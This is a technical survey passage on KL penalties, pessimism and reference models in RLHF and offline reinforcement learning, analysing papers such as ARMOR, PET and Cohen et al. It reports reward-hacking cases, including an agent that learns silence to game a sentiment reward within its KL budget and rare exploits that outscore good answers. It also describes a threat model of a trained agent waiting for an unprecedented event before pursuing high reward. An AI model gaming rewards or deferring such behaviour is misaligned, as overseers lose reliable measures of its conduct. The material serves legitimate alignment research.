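Some of what a model inherits from its reference is a matter of taste. Suppose 60% of people prefer a suggestion of tea to one of coffee, but the reference suggests coffee 90% of the time. With an accurate reward model, π* suggests tea 14% of the time at β = 1, 87% at β = 0.1 and almost always at β = 0.01. A β of about 0.16 would match the 60% preference, but a prompt with different odds would need a different value.

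Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this an algorithmic bias because it persists even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Replacing the reference with a bonus for randomness removes the bias in theory, since the best policy then gives each reply with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the reply's reward. In practice the bonus also encourages nonsense, so their working version applies it only to text to which the reference assigns a reasonably high probability, and keeps the usual penalty for the rest.

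They compared this with standard RLHF on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For pairs of sampled replies, they measured the KL divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. With β at 0.1, the drop for Llama was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.37 at one setting, and the replies were nearly twice as long. The measure also uses the reward model as the standard, so it cannot detect the reward model's own errors.

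Removing the penalty would make the bias towards majorities worse. Xiao and colleagues prove that a model that maximises reward alone always gives the highest-scoring reply, even if only 51% of people prefer it. A small β has nearly the same effect. If 80% of people prefer one of two replies and the reference model gives both equal probability, π* gives the popular one 99.9999% of the time at β = 0.1. Slocum and colleagues trace this to the KL penalty, which rewards both varied output and output that is probable under the reference, with the single weight β setting the strength of both.

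They give the two jobs separate weights, α for variety and β for the reference. For two replies, the optimal policy becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α)·p(y)^(1/α)

where p(y) is the share of people who prefer y. Standard RLHF sets α equal to β. Raising α to 1 stops training from exaggerating majorities, while a small β leaves the reference little influence. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α in between. They suggest that this is because much disagreement among raters is noise: 37% of judgements in their dataset conflicted. Amplifying a majority is useful when the minority has simply made an error, but it misrepresents people when they really do want different things.

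### Collapse onto a shortcut

A model can also go wrong by keeping too little of its reference, because reverse KL only lightly penalises dropping outputs that are common in the reference. Suppose that a reference solves 20% of problems with a shortcut, such as guessing a pattern from small cases, and 80% with sound methods. If training raises the shortcut's share to 99.9%, the reverse KL divergence is 1.6 nats. Even if the sound methods disappear, it reaches only log 5, or 1.61 nats. The forward KL divergence is already 5.0 nats at 99.9% and grows without limit as the sound methods vanish.

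In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this failure in mathematics training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a relative of GRPO that has no KL penalty, and stopped just before its scores on the 2024 AIME questions began to fall. They then resumed training from that checkpoint with different KL penalty strengths (β), using the checkpoint as the reference model. With no penalty, AIME scores fell immediately while the training reward kept rising. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, they fell later. With β at 1.0, they did not collapse, but the model stopped improving.

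The flawed gradient of GRPO's usual KL estimate doesn't seem to explain the result, because the same pattern appeared with an estimate whose gradient is correct. The result also fits the late collapse that Huang, Xu and Li observed despite a KL penalty.

The ARMOR paper attributes the decline to shortcuts. Its evidence is that raising β cut the reverse KL divergence sharply but the forward KL divergence much less, as expected if the model were dropping the reference's other methods. But a model that merely stops giving wrong answers shows the same asymmetry. If the reference is right 40% of the time and correct answers earn a reward of 1, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 has a reverse KL divergence of 0.9 nats and a forward one of 5.1, even though it keeps the correct methods in their original proportions. The falling AIME scores are better evidence that the model lost something useful.

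For each training question, ARMOR adds back one correct answer sampled from the reference model and verified by a checker. This alone prevented the collapse. ARMOR also adjusts the training objective to treat the model and the reference as a mixture, which raised scores further. Across three sets of mathematics questions, the average score rose from 40.6% with the best DAPO checkpoint to 45.8% with ARMOR for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and from 45.6% to 54.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base. When another algorithm replaced DAPO, the gain was only 1.7 points, and scores on science and general knowledge fell slightly. The ARMOR models also had at least 200 more training steps than the checkpoints they started from, although ordinary DAPO did not benefit from more steps.

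ARMOR thus improved the model by preserving part of the reference more firmly. This was safe because the checker separated correct answers from mistakes. A learned reward might score some of the reference's mistakes as correct, and the method would then train the model on them again for every question.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proposes a related change to the penalty. It measures KL divergence only among correct answers, so giving fewer wrong answers adds no penalty. In its experiments, this allowed larger accuracy gains than the ordinary penalty while preserving variety among correct answers. This method also requires a way to identify correct answers.

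### Where the pressure to collapse comes from

Maximising expected reward can itself cause collapse, as Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue. They study a simple model that picks one of several outcomes, and they call an outcome's reward minus the current average reward its advantage, written a. Under idealised training without a penalty, two outcomes i and j with probabilities p_i and p_j change according to

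d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

A common outcome gets a larger push because the model produces it more often. Suppose that one correct answer has a probability of 60%, another correct answer 10%, and wrong answers 30%. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.7, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.3. Multiplying that advantage by each answer's probability gives pushes of 0.18 and 0.03, a difference of 0.15, so the first answer's 6-to-1 lead over the second grows even though their rewards are equal. The growth slows as the wrong answers disappear, because the advantages shrink towards zero.

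A KL penalty opposes this. With the penalty, the optimal policy for the same example keeps the lead at exactly 6 to 1 for any β above zero. More generally, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every action some probability, so does the penalised optimum. The guarantee is weak on its own, since that probability may be tiny, but it does mean that complete collapse is inevitable only without the penalty. When a penalised model loses equally good methods, as may have happened in the ARMOR experiments, the training process is a more likely cause than the optimum itself.

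Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by how often that outcome appears in the current batch of attempts. Training then settles on producing each outcome with probability proportional to its reward. In a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one, while the new method found all four. This proportionality is a drawback when rewards are unreliable or poor answers earn partial credit. In the earlier example, where the familiar answer A scores 0.5 and the better answer B and the exploit C each score 1, the exploit would appear 40% of the time.

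### An imitator in an unfamiliar situation

The reference model is usually an imitation. A language model learns to predict what people write, and developers then treat closeness to the model as closeness to people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this inference can fail. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but the reference model gives it a 1% chance. The reference model still predicts the person well, and a trained model that copies it exactly receives no penalty. But the trained model takes the action 1% of the time, so its KL divergence from the person is infinite.

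Unfamiliar situations widen the gap, because a careful imitator with little evidence has to leave many possibilities open. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how a person behaves and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant that predicts the same behaviour until some unprecedented event, after which it predicts that the person will pursue high reward. Both fit all past data equally well. A variant whose program is 20 bits longer therefore keeps about a millionth of the original's weight.

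A trained model can wait for the event and then follow the variant. Its total penalty is at most about 20·log 2, or 13.9 nats, no matter how long it does so or how safely the people behaved. More training data helps only because the simplest events that have yet to occur become more complex, which happens extremely slowly.

Real language models are not ideal imitators, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained an agent based on Mixtral, a language model released in 2023, to play a teacher in a conversation. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral also wrote the student's lines and served as the reference model. The agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation instead of a penalty.

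When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once the conversation had gone quiet, Mixtral also predicted more silence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent moved partway towards this behaviour. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

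An agent with a 10-nat budget can always adopt a behaviour that its reference shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond to a student's friendly remarks with repeated silence even that often. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator while moving more than 10 nats from the people the imitator copies. The reward was also at fault, since it gave silence half the maximum score. But the budget was meant to limit the harm from a flawed reward, and it still let the agent exploit this flaw.

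Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If the set includes the true hypothesis, limiting the agent's KL divergence from this reference guarantees the same limit on its divergence from the demonstrator, and an action the demonstrator would never take keeps a probability of zero. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. They suggest that a group of models might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because every model in the group might fail to account for the same possibility.

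## Do pessimistic value estimates reject good options?

A pessimistic learner rejects a good option when it has too little data to be confident in it. Suppose a learner must choose between two options using only records of past trials, in which rewards ranged from 0 to 1. Option A averaged 0.60 over 1,000 trials, and option B averaged 0.75 over 10. The learner allows for an error of 0.95/√n in an average of n trials, which is close to the usual 95% margin when most rewards are near 0 or 1.

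| | Trials | Average | Margin | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| B | 10 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1 (the maximum) |

The learner compares the lower estimates and picks A. If B's average is accurate, this gives up 0.15 in reward every time.

The loss comes from missing data, so more data can remove it. If B went on averaging 0.75, its lower estimate would overtake A's at 28 trials, which is 18 more than it has had. If B is really worth only 0.45, running those 18 trials instead of using A would cost about 2.7 in total. That is cheap if the learner will face the same choice thousands of times and a bad trial does no lasting harm. (Where trials are dangerous, the learner might ask a person about B instead.)

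Even a cautious learner need not choose A. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that guarding against low reward can lead to a different choice from guarding against high regret, which is the gap between the reward of the best option and that of the chosen one. If the learner picks A, its regret could reach 0.43, because A might be worth 0.57 and B might be worth 1. If it picks B, its regret is at most 0.18, so a learner that minimises its worst-case regret picks B. It would still reject an option with no trials, which could be worth anything from 0 to 1, because picking that option risks a regret of 0.63.

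The case for pessimism gets stronger as the number of options grows. Suppose 100 options each pay 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and each has had 10 trials. There is a two-in-three chance that at least one paid out 9 or 10 times. Such an option looks far better than A, and even its lower estimate, about 0.60, is higher than A's. A learner with many options therefore needs wider margins. A standard formula for being 95% sure that all K intervals are right at once sets the margin at √(log(40K)/(2n)). With 100 options that is about 2.04/√n, and B would need 91 trials to overtake A. With a million options B would need 148. The number of trials grows slowly, but good options have to meet a higher standard of evidence because there are so many bad ones.

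### The pessimism bound

Let R(a) be the true value of option a, r̂(a) its average in the data and b(a) its margin, and assume that every average is within its margin of the truth. The learner picks the option â with the highest r̂ − b. Then for any rival a,

R(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a) − b(a) ≥ R(a) − 2b(a)

The first step holds because â's true value is at least its lower estimate, the second because â has the highest lower estimate, and the third because the rival's average is at most b(a) below its true value. So the learner falls short of any rival by at most 2b(a), the full width of the rival's interval, regardless of the chosen option's margin.

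In the example, the learner can fall short of A by at most 0.06 and of B by at most 0.60. The first bound is useful, but the second guarantees almost nothing because rewards only run from 0 to 1. As Jiang and Xie stress, the bound holds against every rival, not just the best one, so the learner does nearly as well as the best option that the data cover properly.

For a learner that picks the option with the highest average, the same argument gives a shortfall of at most b(a) + b(â), which includes the margin of the option it picked. That margin may be large, because options with few trials are the most likely to have misleadingly high averages. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a general version for any decision based on an imperfect score. A large overestimate of any one option can ruin the decision, but underestimates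 do little harm as long as at least one good option is not underestimated.

They argue that a learner that isn't pessimistic will usually do badly on real tasks. Most possible policies are poor, and the data contain little information about most of them, so a policy that looks good by accident will probably be poor. This seems right for a language model, which can produce far more replies than anyone could rate.

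Buckman and colleagues also consider subtracting only a fraction α of the margin. The shortfall is then at most

(1 + α)·b(a) + (1 − α)·(largest margin of any option)

This guarantee is tightest at α = 1, but they expect the best setting to generally lie between 0 and 1. In the two-option example, the learner switches to B once α is below about 0.55. Because the guarantee covers the worst case, a developer who thinks that case unlikely has reason to set α below 1.

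### The best that fixed data allow

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the bound to tasks with many steps, where each action affects what situations come next. They also explain why a learner that relies on its averages goes wrong. The errors in an option's average cancel out over repeated datasets if the option is picked in advance, but not if the learner picks it because its average was high. They call this a spurious correlation between the choice and the errors, and prove that pessimism removes it.

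What remains is the uncertainty about the best policy itself. With high probability, the pessimistic learner's shortfall is at most twice the total margin along the path that the best policy would take:

shortfall ≤ 2·Σ E[margin at step h, following the best policy]

It makes no difference how well the data cover other paths. The learner doesn't need to know in advance which path is best, either.

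Jin and colleagues then prove that no learner can do much better in the worst case. For any algorithm, there is some task and dataset on which the expected ratio of its shortfall to that total margin, before scaling, is at least a fixed constant. They therefore call the pessimistic policy the "best effort" possible with the data. They analyse tasks with H steps, in which rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. In this setting, the upper bound exceeds the lower one by a factor of about d·H, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 features and 10 steps, that is a factor of 1,000. Using the data differently reduces the dependence on d to its square root.

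"Best effort" also means less than it may suggest. In the two-option example, a learner that follows the averages picks B and does better than the pessimist whenever B's average is roughly right. The theorem shows only that every learner does badly in some situation, not how common such situations are.

The guarantee is almost useless for options missing from the data. An untried option's margin is as wide as the whole range of rewards, so the chosen option could be worse than it by any amount and still satisfy the bound. Zhao and colleagues' example of two worlds that produce identical data shows why no algorithm can fix this without further assumptions.

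Assuming that the values of separate features add up can make an untried option much less uncertain. Suppose that a reply's value is one number for accuracy plus another for brevity, and that the data contain 100 trials of replies that are only accurate and 100 of replies that are only brief. By Jin and colleagues' formula, the margin for a reply that is both is about 0.14 times the margin for a reply with a feature nobody has tried. A pessimistic learner could well choose a reply that is both, even though no one has rated one. But if writers usually achieve brevity by cutting the caveats that make a reply accurate, the two numbers don't add up to the reply's value, and the narrow margin is wrong.

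### More data helps pessimism but not proximity

A pessimistic learner can also do much better than the behaviour policy that produced its data. Suppose the behaviour policy chose an option worth 0.4 900 times and an option worth 0.8 100 times. Copying that policy earns 0.44 on average. If the averages in the data are accurate, subtracting a margin of 0.95/√n for an option chosen n times gives lower estimates of 0.37 and 0.71, so the pessimistic learner always picks the better option and earns 0.8 on average.

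Under a proximity penalty with the behaviour policy as the reference and β = 0.5, the optimal policy for the same data picks the better option only 20% of the time. With 1,000 times as many trials, the margins in the pessimistic estimates would shrink to almost nothing, but the penalised policy would still pick the better option 20% of the time.

Buckman and colleagues treat this as the basic defect of proximity penalties. They show that such a penalty is equivalent to pessimism with the crudest possible measure of uncertainty, which assumes the worst about every departure from the data. (Their penalty measures the distance between distributions with total variation instead of KL divergence.) When they increased the dataset in a small grid world from 1 sample to 200,000, the learner with uncertainty-based margins approached the best possible performance, but the one with a proximity penalty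 did not.

They expected better uncertainty estimates to make proximity methods obsolete. At the time, though, they thought nobody could compute a useful uncertainty estimate for a neural network, so they saw proximity as the only theoretically justified choice. They also trained neural networks on 500,000 recorded steps from each of four simplified Atari games. The pessimistic method generally did well whether the data came from a skilled player or a random one. The exception was Freeway, where it barely improved on imitation, while a learner with no pessimism was nearly optimal when the data were moderately random. Given their doubts about uncertainty estimates for neural networks, the pessimistic method was probably a proximity penalty, so the Freeway result is better evidence against proximity than against uncertainty-based pessimism.

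### When cautious estimates add up

In a task with several steps, reasonable lower estimates for each step can add up to an unreasonably low one for the whole task. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such excessive pessimism can rule out good policies and do as much damage as having no pessimism.

As a simplified example, suppose a treatment has two stages, each worth between 0 and 1. Records show that the whole treatment is worth 1.2 but not how much each stage contributes. Either stage could be worth as little as 0.2, so adding these two minimums gives 0.4. A learner that scores treatments this way would choose another treatment known to be worth 0.8 instead. But the stages cannot both be worth 0.2, because then the total would not be 1.2.

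Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by applying pessimism once to each policy instead of separately to each action. A value function predicts the total future reward from any situation and action. For each policy, they keep every value function that fits the recorded rewards and transitions, and take the lowest total that any of them predicts from the starting point. The learner picks the policy whose lowest total is highest. In the example, every value function that fits the records predicts a total of 1.2 for the treatment, so the learner picks it.

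Their guarantee splits the possible shortfall into a part for situations the data cover and a part for situations they don't. The second part can be small even for a policy that often leaves the data, if all the surviving value functions nearly agree about what happens in those situations. The method thus penalises disagreement among plausible explanations, which should worry a developer more than unfamiliarity. In the linear setting with a small number of actions, it also needs less data than Jin and colleagues' method, by a factor of roughly d.

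The strongest version is computationally intractable because it has to search over all policies and work out the worst case for each. Xie and colleagues offer a practical version that alternates between finding the lowest plausible value function for the current policy and shifting the policy towards actions with high values under that function. Its guaranteed error generally shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/5), where n is the amount of data, compared with n^(−1/2) for the strongest version. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes 32 times as much data instead of 4 times.

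Both approaches lose their guarantees in practice when they use neural networks. Jiang and Xie explain that the policy-level method requires an optimisation that is hard to get working with neural networks, so programmers substitute more familiar updates, to which the proof doesn't apply. The action-by-action method needs a reliable margin for every prediction. Programmers commonly compute this margin from the network's last layer, but then the proof doesn't apply either. It therefore mostly takes experiments to find out whether a neural network's pessimism rejects too many good options.

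### Pessimistic reward models

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tested whether a pessimistic reward model could replace the proximity penalty. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model r and trains it further to minimise

(average r of the best-of-n choices) − (average r of the reference's replies) + w·(error in predicting people's choices)

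At each step, the current reward model selects the best of n sampled replies, and training lowers that reply's score relative to the reference's. The last term, with weight w, stops the scores from falling so far that the model no longer fits the human comparisons, so a high score remains only if the comparisons support it. In the earlier example with a good rare answer B and an exploit C, training would lower both scores unless the comparisons supported a high score for B.

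The main experiment used the Reddit summarisation task and Pythia models with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged each summary against one written by a person. The starting model won 25.6% of these comparisons. Choosing the best of n summaries gave these win rates:

| Summaries to choose from | Ordinary reward | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
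| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

The pessimistic reward gave better results at every sample size, so its benefits outweighed the harm from any good summaries it rejected. It is less clear why it did better. The ordinary reward's results never fell as the number of summaries grew, so they don't show the decline that usually marks overoptimisation, and the gap between the two rewards narrowed from 9.8 points with 16 summaries to 2.6 with 128. The extra training may just have improved the reward model, for instance by showing it more of the starting model's own summaries.

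Xu and colleagues then trained the model itself with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used each reward with and without a KL penalty:

| | Win rate with penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic reward | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward collapsed, while training on the pessimistic reward produced the best result in the table. The model that achieved it was 114 nats from its reference, a distance the penalty would normally rule out. Adding the penalty to the pessimistic reward lowered the win rate by 4.8 points, which suggests that combining the two forms of conservatism can reject good policies that either would allow alone.

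On summarisation, however, PET without a penalty beat the usual method, an ordinary reward with a penalty, by only 0.6 points. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PET scored 98.3 and the usual method 91.8. The model that scored those reviews had also supplied the training preferences, so the score measured exactly what the reward model was meant to learn. The summarisation result is probably the better guide to how PET would do with human preferences, although the judge there was still a language model.

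PET's guarantee has the same limit as the pessimism bound. Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling with their reward does nearly as well as best-of-n sampling with any other reward, provided the data cover the rival policy. If the human comparisons contain nothing like a better kind of summary, the theorem does not guarantee that PET will find it. The theorem also does not apply to the most striking result, because the PPO policy had moved 114 nats, whereas choosing the best of 64 replies moves a policy at most about 3.2 nats from the model it samples from.

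### Taking the lowest of several scores

An older approach trains several reward models on the same comparisons, usually from different random starting points, and scores each reply by the lowest of their scores. Unlike a KL penalty, such an ensemble can distinguish B from C. Suppose five models score the familiar answer A at about 0.5, B between 0.8 and 1.1, and C between 0.1 and 1.6. The lowest scores are about 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, so the learner picks B.

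This works only if the models' scores differ for the exploit but agree for the good answer. If every model has learned from the same data that longer replies are better, all of them will overrate a long, empty reply, and even the lowest score will be too high. In a 2023 paper that Xu and colleagues cite, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

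The lowest score can also be too pessimistic, and adding models makes this worse. Suppose the models' scores for B are spread around an accurate average of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest of five scores will be about 0.65 on average, which still beats A. The lowest of 20 will be about 0.44, and the learner will usually reject B, even though the evidence for B has not changed. Subtracting a fixed multiple of the standard deviation from the average score keeps the penalty from growing with the number of models, but the developer has to choose the multiple.

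### Choosing among sampled answers

Pessimism is easiest to apply when a model has already written a batch of answers and a reward model must choose one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how good that choice can be. They assume that the reward model has a known average squared error, ε², on answers sampled from the base model. To measure how well the base model covers a better policy, they divide the better policy's probability for each answer by the base model's, then average this ratio over answers sampled from the better policy. The average, C, is 1/p if the better policy always gives the same answer and the base model gives that answer with probability p.

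They prove that for any method of choosing, there are cases where it falls short of the better policy by at least

¼·√(C·ε²)

If rewards run from 0 to 1, ε² is 0.0001 and the good answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the unavoidable shortfall is 0.25. This is because a reward model can have a low average error and still be badly wrong about a rare answer. A model that was perfect on everything else and wrong by a full point on that one answer would have an average squared error of only 0.0001. For an answer with a probability of 1 in 100, the same formula gives a shortfall of 0.025.

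Under strict conditions, ordinary best-of-n sampling can reach the best achievable performance if the developer picks n well, but it gets worse once n is too large. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, and prove that it achieves the best possible guarantee and does not eventually get worse as samples are added. In tests on school mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while their method's accuracy rose and then levelled off.

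Their method is pessimistic in a particular sense. It penalises the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the base model's. Depending on how one scales the penalty, the best policy has the form

π(y) = π_ref(y)·max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's probability now rises in a straight line with its reward instead of exponentially. With β = 0.1, the rare answers B and C become 6 times as likely as before, compared with about 150 times under a KL penalty. Inflating C's score from 1 to 2 let it take over under the KL penalty, but here C becomes only 16 times as likely as in the reference and still almost never appears.

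B almost never appears either. The method uses an answer's rarity under the base model as the measure of its uncertainty, so it behaves like a strict proximity penalty. This makes sense if the developer knows only the reward model's average error on the base model's answers. A developer who can estimate the uncertainty of each answer should be able to do better. For example, Yu and colleagues' unfamiliarity penalty beat even the peak accuracy of ordinary selection on school mathematics.

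Strict pessimism can also take a lot of compute. When Xu and colleagues tried InferenceTimePessimism on their summaries, they could use only 64 samples, whereas the original work used 8,192. The win rate was low, which they thought was probably due to the small number of samples, so they left the method out of their comparison.

### When optimism does better

In this setting, optimism means trusting the highest score. Whether it beats pessimism depends largely on the upper tail of the scores, that is, on what lies behind the very highest ones. Suppose that each answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and that both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The expected quality of an answer is then half its score, however high the score is, so the top-scoring answer is always the best choice. Now suppose instead that one answer in 1,000 is an exploit of average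 quality that scores 10, far above anything else. The expected quality of the top-scoring answer is as follows:

| Answers sampled | Normal errors only | With rare exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

When the reward model's errors are normal, a cautious developer who stops at 100 samples gets quality 0.95 lower than one who draws 10,000. But stopping at 100 prevents a collapse in quality if the model has rare exploits. The two cases look almost the same at 10 samples, so a developer could not tell from a small test which kind of reward model they have.

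A few scores far above the rest are a warning sign, but they do not prove that the reward model is wrong. On a hard problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts, the correct answer may also rightly score 10. The scores would look the same as in the case with exploits, but rejecting the outliers would discard the only correct answers. To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to check some of the high-scoring answers without relying on the reward model.

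## Can a model trained near its starting point find what that starting point could not?

A higher score on single attempts can't settle this, because training may only have made the model more likely to give answers that its starting model already gave now and then. Researchers therefore let both models attempt each problem many times and compare pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

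1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test consists of an easy problem, which the starting model solves 30% of the time, and a hard one, which it solves 1% of the time. Training raises the success rate on the easy problem to 90% but lowers it on the hard one to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the starting model 15.5%. With 256 attempts, the trained model averages 50% and the starting model 96%, because the starting model nearly always solves each problem at least once. Researchers call this reversal a crossover, and many take it as evidence that training makes a model more reliable on problems its starting model could already solve, without teaching it to solve new ones.

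A problem that a model never solves in testing, as in the RAPO tests, may be hard for it rather than impossible. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average will still fail 256 times in a row about 28% of the time.

### Questions gained and lost

Much of the debate began with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested models trained with verifiable rewards on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each (small k), but the starting models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In a training run of their own, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the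 share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Hundreds of attempts also give a model more chances to reach the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The pattern was similar in programming, where passing every test by guesswork is nearly impossible.

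They also measured the probability of the trained model's solutions under the starting model, and found that these were among its most likely outputs. This test used only two competition problems, so it is weak support for their conclusion that the starting model limits what the trained model can do. Distillation gave a different result. A model trained to imitate solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its own starting model at every k they tried.

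An average score can hide which questions a model has gained or lost the ability to solve, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models question by question in *The Invisible Leash*. They counted a question as solved if at least one attempt passed the check, and they allowed most models between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts, depending on the test.

| Trained model | Questions gained | Questions lost |
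|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 26 | 86 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. ProRL lost 175 and gained 48, a ratio of nearly four to one, partly because there were more questions to lose than to gain. Its starting model had solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions, and ProRL lost 6.8% of those. It gained 5.7% of the 841 that the starting model had failed. These rates are much closer than the raw counts, but they aren't a fair comparison either, because some of the 841 may be too hard for any model of this size.

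Most of the benefit came on questions that both models could solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right 96% of the time with one attempt and its starting model 12%, though both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and its starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and its starting model 40%. The trained model is much better on both tasks for a user who wants one good answer.

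### When a crossover is real

Some published crossovers may be products of the test. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found that the maximum length of an answer can decide the result. An answer that reaches the limit before it finishes counts as wrong, and starting models often write at greater length than trained ones. He compared DeepScaleR, a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, with its starting model on the same 1,000 problems at three limits:

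| Token limit | Starting model's answers cut off | DeepScaleR's answers cut off | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | none |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | visible, but not statistically supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | statistically supported |

Here a tight token limit hid a real loss by handicapping the starting model. In programming, a tight limit instead created an apparent loss. At 8,000 tokens, the results did not support a loss for DeepScaleR or ProRL. At 2,000 tokens, both trailed the starting model at every k, but more of their answers were cut off than the starting model's.

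Sampling error is a further problem. The estimates for k = 50 and k = 51 come from almost the same data, so if one is too low by chance, the other will be too. Separate error bars at each k therefore can't show that the difference between the two curves has changed sign. Chen Yang draws a confidence band around the whole difference curve and accepts a crossover only if the band is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger one.

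He applied this test to nine public models at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. One narrowly passed, but not after a correction for the number of tests. The nine included four models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence, whose curves all visibly crossed between k = 25 and k = 74. Those losses may still be real, because with 1,000 problems the test had only about a 21% chance of detecting a loss as small as ProRL's apparent loss at 16,000 tokens.

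For a fairer comparison, he collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data, and allowed 32,000 tokens and 128 attempts:

| Trained model | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 | Supported loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | yes |
| ProRL 1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | no |
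| Skywork-OR1 7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | no |

The smaller models fell behind at between about 11 and 63 attempts. The larger ones might still fall behind beyond 128, since Wu and colleagues counted net losses for both when they allowed thousands of attempts on other questions. It is unclear whether size explains the difference, because the models also had different training data and recipes. Still, this kind of training clearly does not always make a model fall behind within a practical number of attempts.

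### Problems that lock onto a wrong answer

Chen Yang found that when a model lost coverage in training, its performance on hard problems changed unevenly. The starting model solved two problems from the 2024 AIME competition equally often, 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times in 128 and never solved the other. When he split the attempts into two halves, the same contrast appeared in each, so chance doesn't explain it.

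DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed every attempt at 33 of the 1,060 problems (3.1%) that the starting model had solved at least once. These failures account for the whole deficit at k = 128. That is partly true by definition, since a model can only fall behind at 128 attempts by never solving problems that its starting model solved. Some of the failures are probably bad luck. The starting model had solved 16 of DeepScaleR's 33 problems, and 12 of ProRL's, only once in 128 attempts. If its true success rate on such a problem is 1 in 128, it would itself fail every attempt in a repeat of the test 37% of the time.

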